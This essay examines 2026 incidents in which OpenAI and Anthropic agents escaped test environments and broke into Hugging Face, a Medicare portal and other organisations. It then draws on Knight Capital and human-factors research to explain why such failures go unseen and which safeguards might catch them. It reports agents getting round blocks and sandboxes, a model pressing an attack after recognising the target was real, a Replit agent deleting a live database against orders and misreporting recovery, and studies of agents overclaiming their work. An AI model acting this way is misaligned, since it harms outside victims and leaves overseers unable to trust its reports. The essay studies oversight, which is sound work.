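OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but it doesn't say when somebody first looked at the alert or connected it with ExploitGym. The delay could have come from an unanswered page, a slow diagnosis, a long argument or a missing stop button. A better rota would help if the page went unanswered, but not if there was no stop button.

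OpenAI and Hugging Face could confirm that their incidents were connected only by comparing records. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the keys while dealing with its own break-in. Willison (2026) picks this out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

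The second stop was more thorough than the first, but it took longer to complete. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the main model's family was shut down. But OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of that model to 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had overlooked. This time OpenAI did not automatically let even lower-risk cyber tests resume.

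### What the independent review covered

OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, to study the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They estimated that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack.

The review provides good evidence about the agents but very little about the staff. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded both the sighting in May and the five and a half hours on 19 July. Nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The advice of 27 June fell within the period, but the researchers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. METR based its description of the pause and the restart on what OpenAI told it.

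The terms also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. It admits in a footnote that it made some drafting and redaction choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

Three people had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist found the agents "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

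According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that investigators need to be able to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to do a thorough investigation. In this case, the investigators had most of the relevant transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents and the data. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and its training was outside the scope of their investigation.

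Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times (republished by The Indian Express) that the review covered only a small part of what happened. He thinks the later attack on OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had dealt with it. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would improve its support for future investigations. Both can be right, because few companies have shown outsiders this much of a failure, but OpenAI still chose which part they saw.

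### The objections from Congress

On 10 August, Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 House colleagues asked OpenAI to publish its logs and answer 23 questions (Casar, 2026). Among other things, they asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident, what rules it had for reporting incidents to its leaders, and whether staff had followed those rules. OpenAI's August report mentions an existing plan for responding to safety incidents but doesn't say whether anyone used it on 27 June.

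OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week after the deadline, mostly by pointing to material it and others had published. In a second letter two days later, Casar (2026) called this insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs, and he did not accept that six days of supervised access for investigators it had picked could replace them. Several questions remained unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests.

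Casar also wrote that OpenAI's security systems had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and that OpenAI let evaluations continue both times. He is right about June, but for July he leaves out the pause that OpenAI described to METR. That pause covered only "a number of evaluations", and the failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July suggest that some agents were still running. The restart would have been a stronger basis for his complaint about July.

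In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood any information, and why they had received data for so short a period. He also asked about a finding by outside researchers, who had discovered nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and cut off access. If they are right, somebody at the company had another reason for concern before the restart, but so far this is only the researchers' inference, which Blumenthal repeated in his question.

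Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. The answer would show whether anyone above the response team had a chance to question the restart. None of the three letters includes a question about who approved the restart. Casar's first letter comes closest, with a question about why OpenAI thought it was safe to resume training after a later pause.

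The agents' logs show what the agents did, but the reasons for restarting them would be in staff messages, the incident record and whatever form the approver signed. Those documents would also be safer to release, because the logs contain working attack methods and may contain data taken from Hugging Face.

State prosecutors may get the documents first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and The Next Web adds that 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents. EU law may help less. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents with powerful general-purpose models applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

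### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a quicker response. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) found little self-reflection about decision-making or safety culture in OpenAI's report. Hindsight is a reasonable defence for some of the decisions, but not all.

The on-call staff on 27 June deserve some sympathy. They saw what looked like hacking during a hacking test, and OpenAI doesn't suggest they had any sign of harm to outsiders. Whether it was reasonable to leave the run alone depends largely on how many similar alerts they handled, which OpenAI hasn't published. The decision looks like ordinary triage if they had cleared 200 that month and all the others were harmless, but careless if this was one of three.

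But they had also confirmed that agents were moving beyond the test, and no customer was depending on the run. A pause would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result. They therefore had good reason to pause the run even without knowing about Hugging Face.

Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to new runs, launched after the restart, and escaped by a different route. If staff had stopped the June run, patched the same flaw and restarted under the same conditions, a similar breach could have happened sooner. An earlier stop would have helped mainly if it had given someone time to examine what the models had learned to do.

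The restart is harder to excuse. After a human break-in, it makes sense to fix the security hole and resume operations, because the intruder is outside and has to find another way in. Here the intruders were the agents under test, and OpenAI was about to start more of them inside its own network. Whoever approved the restart could have asked whether anyone had seen the agents get out before, since two groups of colleagues knew something about it.

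After one serious escape, it was reasonable to expect there might be another, even though nobody could have identified the second flaw in advance. The approver may have been badly briefed. Most of the responsibility lies with whoever was supposed to give the approver the earlier findings, or with the test managers if nobody had that job.

### Would a 30-minute rule have changed the outcome?

OpenAI's later rule requires a pause unless staff can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. The table applies this rule to the events of that summer and assumes that each alert would have counted as severe.

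| Moment | Effect of the rule | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | None, because a team saw the problem without an alert | None |
| 27 June | Staff would have had to pause the run | An earlier investigation, but perhaps the same restart |
| 5 July | Staff would have had to pause the activity | Little, because they took the service offline the same day |
| 7 July | None, because the rule covers stopping | None |
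| 8 to 13 July | None without an alert | None, unless better monitoring had raised one |
| 19 July | Staff would have had to pause the activity by about 12:33 | About five hours less for agents inside OpenAI's systems |

On 27 June, responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the on-call staff couldn't have avoided a pause by calling the alert a false alarm.

The gain on 19 July is less certain than it appears in the table. Staff might not have classed unusual account activity as severe, and at first they didn't know which tests to stop. If they had paused the right ones by 12:33, they could have kept the agents from reading the 956 secrets, but the pause would have come six days too late to help Hugging Face.

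The rule could have helped most between 8 and 13 July, but only if an alert had triggered it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A pause half an hour after that alert might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but the company made it after learning what to look for. The security team would also have had to distinguish that alert from every false alarm the same system produced that week.

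No rule about stopping would have affected the decision on 7 July. OpenAI has promised to clarify who approves a restoration, which should at least make the next approver identifiable. But a named approver who had heard only that the flaw was patched and the service rebuilt could still have approved the restoration in good faith. That person would also have needed the findings from May and June, and the authority to keep the tests off until someone had explained the findings.

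## Why do failures go unseen when someone is responsible for them?

While agents were breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had staff with the authority to stop them, but none of those people knew about the attack. A person assigned to respond to an agent's failures may not hear about them, or may not recognise them as failures when she does.

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the payment agent a new bank account number, and the agent updates the supplier's record. The head of accounts payable is responsible for dealing with fraud. For her to prevent the loss, five things have to happen before the next payment goes out:

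1. The failure leaves a trace. The accounting system records that the agent changed the account number, and when.
2. The trace raises an alert. Software notices that the change came from an unfamiliar email address and flags it.
3. Someone attends to the alert, which means opening it and reading it.
4. That person diagnoses the problem correctly. She sees that it is a fraud, when most such changes are just suppliers switching banks.
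5. Her stop takes effect. She halts the agent and holds the payment while the money is still in the company's account.

### How the losses add up

Even if each of these five links is fairly reliable, the whole chain may not be. The table follows 1,000 such failures using invented probabilities. Each probability applies only to failures that got through all the earlier links.

| Link | Probability | Failures still on course to be caught | Lost at this link |
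|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a trace | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| Raises an alert | 0.8 | 720 | 180 |
| Someone attends | 0.9 | 648 | 72 |
| Correct diagnosis | 0.8 | 518 | 130 |
| Stop takes effect | 0.95 | 492 | 26 |

The company catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 49%, of the failures in time. If naming an owner ensures that someone attends to every alert, the third number becomes 1 and the result rises only to about 55%. The owner reads all 72 alerts that people used to overlook, but she misdiagnoses some and acts too late on others, so she prevents only about 55 more losses.

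Under the same assumptions, either perfect alerts or perfect diagnosis would raise the result to about 62%. An owner who read every alert, understood it and always stopped the agent in time would still catch only 72% of failures, because the other 280 would produce no alert.

A company that fails to prevent a fraud may still discover it later, when the real supplier calls to ask for its money. But repeated fraud isn't necessarily easier to detect. If the accounting system doesn't record changes to bank details, it won't record the change behind the second fraud either.

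### When the agent writes the record

The record of an agent's work that people are most likely to read is the agent's own report, which can be wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes software from a user's description. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin also complained that it had been covering up faults with invented data and false test results. When he asked about recovering the database, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

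Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts. Although Lemkin had been working with the agent for days, he still couldn't rely on what it told him. If he had believed its answer about the rollback, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records he could have restored at once.

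False reports are common, at least in software work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of cases where the agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its claim, 69% of the claims overstated success. One agent said that it had fixed a database and that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run.

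An agent may report that a fix works without testing it and turn out to be right. But the person reading the report can't tell a lucky guess from a tested result, and has no obvious reason to check.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report which files they have reviewed. The researchers gave agents built on 12 models a set of files to review, for example to look for security problems in a billing service, and asked them to explain how they had done the review. All the files would have fitted in each model's working memory. The researchers then compared the final report with a log of what the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

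Even by that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In four out of five of those runs, the agent's report was misleading. The agent claimed a full review in 409 cases and didn't mention the gap in another 213. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the defects the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

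The problem is the misleading reports. The 68% isn't a failure rate, because reading selectively can be a sensible way to review files. Another AI model judged which reports were misleading. All five tasks were file reviews, so an invoice agent could do better or worse. Still, a clerk who is told "all 200 invoices checked against orders" should be able to find out how many orders the agent opened.

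In both studies, the researchers caught the false claims by comparing the reports with the agents' logs, which a busy person relying on the summary wouldn't check.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and neither OpenAI nor the government noticed for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

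OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 am Australian time on 19 June, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

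The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, both had people whose job was to notice breaches like this. Services Australia has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a government investigation will look at why official systems failed to detect the breach.

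After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching through billions of old training and test runs and found the breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this had been a mistake.

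OpenAI emailed its warning at 2:42 am on 10 September to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours, although the agency says it checks that inbox in a "daily sweep". Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email.

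A later incident suggests that an alert can help a lot. OpenAI now has an alarm that goes off during tests if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that this let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but the alarm wasn't the only reason, because OpenAI had also decided to notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. This is also only one case, described by the company itself.

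### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

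The transcripts in this case were clear, but the failure went unseen until someone searched them. One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company in four runs, took passwords and keys, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. The failures were rare, about one run in 23,500, but a company that decided to look for them could find them in two days.

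When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. One of the three was a security company whose scanner routinely installs newly published software packages to check them for malware. The scanner installed a malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had uploaded, and the package stole the company's credentials. The public registry that hosted the package automatically removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic describes no warning from the registry and says it learned about the incident from its own transcripts.

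Anthropic began its review because of what had happened at OpenAI, and OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach followed from the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic contrasts its "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience, which is fair in the sense that no victim had complained. But both discoveries depended on Hugging Face, which noticed its own intruders and said so publicly. If it had missed them too, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three incidents might have gone unnoticed in the logs for much longer.

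Responsibility was also split between Anthropic, which set the task, and Irregular, which supplied the environment. Neither knew that the machines were online. Anthropic says that either of them could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. Even a good monitor would not guarantee an alert, because automated monitors miss some of the misbehaviour that researchers stage to test them.

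### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had alerts of a sort and more than an hour to act on them. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The software was an ordinary trading program, not an AI agent, but the people watching it had much the same job as people watching an agent.

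In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A change in 2005, which Knight never tested, had also broken the check for whether Power Peg had bought or sold enough shares.

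On 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff at about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails, which named the order system and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades of more than 397 million shares. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts as the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out which source the positions were coming from.

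Knight's technology team made things worse when it removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, presumably because that code was the latest change. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. The firm stayed connected to the market throughout and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay a further $12 million to settle the charges.

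Knight's staff didn't read the emails, misdiagnosed the fault, and then, instead of stopping the system, spread the fault to seven more servers. Someone assigned to read the emails might have saved the firm, since there were 89 minutes before 9:30 to look into the error message. After 9:30, many people were paying attention, but they needed a better monitoring display and permission to cut the connection before they understood the cause.

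### Too many alerts and too many recipients

The SEC doesn't say why Knight's staff ignored the emails, but people commonly stop reading messages that seldom matter. In hospitals, this is called alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units at a California hospital for a month. The monitors sounded 187 times a day for each bed, so a nurse who responded to every alarm would have little time left for patients. The researchers checked a sample of more than 12,000 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

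Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the failures it checks for are rare. Suppose the payment agent makes 10,000 payments a month and ten of them are fraudulent. The monitoring software catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments, which produces about 100 false alerts. The clerk therefore gets about five alerts a day, of which roughly one in 14 is real.

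The company makes the software more sensitive so that it flags nine of the ten failures. If it now also flags 5% of honest payments, the clerk gets about 24 alerts a day, and only one in 57 is real. In the five-link chain, the probability of an alert rises from 0.8 to 0.9. But if the extra work means that she properly reads only 70% of the alerts, down from 90%, the company catches 43% of failures, down from 49%.

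Sending alerts to more people may not help much, because each person may feel less need to act when others could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard one of the group apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended. The figure was 62% for those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% for those who believed four others were.

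If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The victim was about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one. The students couldn't see what the others were doing, and neither can engineers who each receive the same page at home. An alert to five engineers may therefore be no more likely to get an answer than an alert to one, and it interrupts five people's evenings.

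A second person at the same screen may not help much in catching failures, even when the two can talk. Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. When the automation failed to report a problem, the crews missed it as often as the individuals did.

When alerts go to a group, each member may leave them to the others. This is a good argument for naming one person to answer each alert, with a deputy if she doesn't respond. It also helps explain why naming an owner might help more in a real company than in the invented example, since the probability that someone in the group responds could be well below 0.9.

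### Does accountability make people more attentive?

Experiments offer some direct support for making people answerable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, and told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. The researchers counted errors of omission, where a student missed a problem because the automation didn't point it out, and errors of commission, where a student followed the automation's advice although other instruments contradicted it.

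Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors. Making them answer for other things, such as their speed, did not bring the same benefit. A company that holds the clerk accountable for how many invoices she clears before five o'clock could make her check less.

The effect may be weaker at work. The students expected an interview as soon as the session ended, whereas the owner of a reliable agent might go a year without anyone asking her about it. In a study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But they may have been more careful people, so the result doesn't show that a manager can make someone feel responsible by putting their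 name on a form.

Something that nearly always works is hard to watch, even for someone who feels responsible for it. Uber had done too little to prevent this problem, known as automation complacency, among its test drivers. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research on it and found that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. In one experiment, volunteers did two tasks by hand while an automated system looked for engine faults. They caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when its reliability kept switching between good and poor. Volunteers who had nothing else to do caught nearly all of the missed faults.

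The payment clerk is closer to the first group. Her agent performs about equally well every day, and she has other work to do. The agent was bought to give her time for that work.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners are complacent, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice. The last conclusion is a little too sweeping, because training about this kind of bias reduced errors of commission in Skitka's study of crews, though not errors of omission. So a warning may teach the clerk to question a payment the agent recommends, but it is less likely to help her notice a forged invoice the agent has passed without comment.

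People sometimes look at the right information and still miss what it means. In Mosier's study, pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed nothing wrong. They shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, though there had been none. Accountability can make people check, but they may find what the alert has led them to expect. OpenAI's on-call staff may have done something similar in June, when they investigated a real intrusion and mistook it for part of a hacking test.

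### What the owner is able to change

The invented example may understate the benefit of naming an owner, because it assumes she only reads alerts. A good owner could also have the software record every change of bank details, get rid of useless alerts and practise telling a fraud from an ordinary change. If she raised attention to 1 and both the alert and the diagnosis to 0.9, the company would catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 69%, of failures. That is 20 percentage points more than before, and most of the gain comes from links other than attention.

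People with a formal duty can still fail to make such improvements, as happened at Knight. US rules required the firm's chief executive to certify each year that its controls complied with the law. He signed in March 2012, five months before the disaster, after eight senior employees had signed certificates of their own. He certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he didn't notice. He and the eight employees believed that the controls were adequate.

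The reviews behind those signatures had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Reviewers never considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The SEC also found that staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate a control or just record that it existed.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault and added an item to a checklist, but nobody went on to ask whether other systems could send out bad orders.

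Knight's chief executive had the power to order better controls but didn't know he needed them. The head of accounts payable, by contrast, may know that the accounting system doesn't record changes to bank details but lack the budget or authority to get the IT department to fix it.

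## What can reveal the failures that a responsible person misses?

The head of accounts payable can't fix a weakness she doesn't know about. The safeguards below could reveal failures, or limit the damage, without relying on her to notice them. Most come from other fields, and organisations have only begun to try them on AI agents.

| Safeguard | Unseen failure it addresses | Experience with AI agents |
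|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation by someone else | The agent's report doesn't match what it did | Researchers have compared agents' reports with logs; the routine check comes from accounting and trading |
| Random audits | A run went wrong without raising an alert | Anthropic has searched its past runs, though not by random sampling |
| Planted faults | A reviewer looks at a failure and doesn't recognise it | Anthropic has run one trial; regular use comes from airports |
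| Reports from outsiders | Only people outside the organisation can see the harm | Outsiders have exposed real incidents |
| Transfer records | Nobody accepted a handover | Borrowed from aviation, hospitals and incident response |
| Stand-down drills | Part of the agent survives a stop | Researchers have tested models' resistance to shutdown; full drills come from emergency planning |
| Restart conditions | The repair didn't work | OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced some, with no test of their effect |
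| Automatic stopping | Nobody answers an alert | OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was still developing this |

### Reconciliation by someone else

After every stop, somebody should compare the agent's account of its work with records that the agent can't write. For the payment agent, that means using the bank's list of payments rather than the accounting system, where the agent itself marks invoices as paid.

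The checker has to look for each payment on the agent's list in the bank's records, to find any that the agent claimed but never made. The checker also has to look for each of the bank's payments on the agent's list, to find any that the agent left out, perhaps because a forgotten sub-agent sent them. Finally, the checker should make sure that the 120 confirmed, 15 unconfirmed and 65 untouched invoices add up to the 200 that came in.

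The technical operator shouldn't be the checker, because he chose the agent's settings, can often edit its logs and may want to show that little went wrong. Similarly, accountants don't let the person who makes payments check the bank statement.

Researchers who compared agents' reports with the agents' logs found many false claims, so a checker has plenty to find. But the researchers had time and complete logs, and they weren't checking work interrupted by a stop, so we don't know how much a busy clerk would catch.

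Reconciliation takes little human effort if software compares the records and passes only the mismatches to a person. A greater difficulty is that all the records can match and still be wrong. When the agent pays a forged invoice, the invoice, the accounting entry and the bank's list all match. Calling the supplier on a number recorded before the agent was put to work would expose the fraud.

### Random audits of past runs

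An agent can also fail in a run that nobody stopped. In a random audit, the organisation selects finished runs at random and has people review them in full, whether or not the runs triggered an alert.

Suppose a share f of all runs contains a failure. A run picked at random is free of failures with probability 1 − f, and all n runs in a sample are free of them with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore:

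1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 0.1%, a review of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one failure. A review of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance requires reviewing about 3 ÷ f runs.

| Share of runs with a failure | Chance that 1,000 runs reveal one | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | About 30,000 |
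| 0.0043% | 4% | About 70,000 |

The last row uses the rate in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that six of 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents. The formula assumes a practically unlimited supply of runs, so it overstates how many need to be checked in this case. With exactly six failures among 141,006 runs, checking about 55,000 would be enough.

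People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that rate, reviewing even 3,000 runs would take more than a year. The record of one invoice is far shorter, so the payment company could review a larger sample.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, reviewing 1,000 runs has a 39% chance of revealing a failure, and a 95% chance takes about 6,000 runs. Rarity may also make failures harder to recognise, because someone who has read 900 clean runs will probably expect the next one to be clean. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of breast screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, and cites vigilance research suggesting that people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare.

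Every run must also have a chance of being picked. Anthropic set out to search all the tests in which its models could have reached the internet, but the AI agents that gathered the transcripts missed a batch. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which was older than the other three.

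Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) says that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It adds that duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, so a company that would rather not report has a reason not to look.

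A random audit could check what such a search leaves out, but only roughly. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% contained one. More than 400,000 transcripts could still contain failures. Random audits are good for estimating how common a failure is, but finding rare disasters requires a targeted search.

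The payment company can more easily check that its list of runs is complete. The model's provider charges for use, so an auditor can compare the bill with the list before drawing the sample.

### Planted faults

An organisation can plant failures to test whether its reviewers recognise them. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Security officers, known as screeners, see threats more often than they otherwise would and learn how well they detect them. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

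*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% and 90%. These figures may not apply to real threats, which are too rare for anyone to measure directly how often screeners catch them.

The main objection is that screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners saw a flaw in 24% of the images, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They thought 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, for instance a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it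 added the threat to a bag. The researchers conclude that the method still serves its purpose but needs better images.

The closest test with AI agents is Anthropic's trial of Claude Code, in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The tasks differ too much to compare that figure fairly with the airport's 88%. But screeners have training, regular feedback and a supervisor who counts their misses, and most people who approve an agent's actions have none of these.

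The payment company could add forged invoices to the clerk's queue, with bank details for an account the company owns, so that it loses no money if she misses one. It would need to plant dozens before judging her, because a clerk who catches only 70% of forgeries still has a 15% chance of catching at least nine of the first ten.

The company should also count the honest invoices that she holds by mistake, because a clerk who held every invoice would catch every forgery but no supplier would be paid. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists four possible outcomes of a screener's decision, depending on whether there is a threat and whether the screener reports one.

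Planted faults take up staff time and can cause resentment if managers use them mainly to punish people. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them afterwards, or the company may investigate one as if it were real.

### Reports from outsiders

A supplier that hasn't been paid may know about a failure before anyone at the company does. To act on such reports, the company needs a published address or phone number, someone who checks it every day, and a rule that lets this person stop the agent. Services Australia had an address for security tips, but OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sat there for almost 36 hours.

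Outsiders have exposed failures that AI companies missed or hadn't disclosed. Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. The Next Web reports that researchers later said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. These cases don't show how often outsiders find such failures.

Outsiders can report only the failures they notice, so companies also have to tell those affected what they find. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only from Anthropic. Hamit reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it discovered the incidents.

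Somebody has to sort genuine reports from spam and mistakes. If an agent does this, the payment agent shouldn't be the one reading complaints about its own payments.

Most reports also arrive after the harm. The payment company could get some earlier by writing to a supplier's old address whenever its bank details change, and waiting a few days before paying into the new account. If a fraudster had requested the change, the real supplier could object before losing any money.

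### A record that somebody accepted control

When one person hands an incident to another, each may believe the other is dealing with it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends recording every transfer of authority. Each record should show who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the transfer, and whether the recipient took control.

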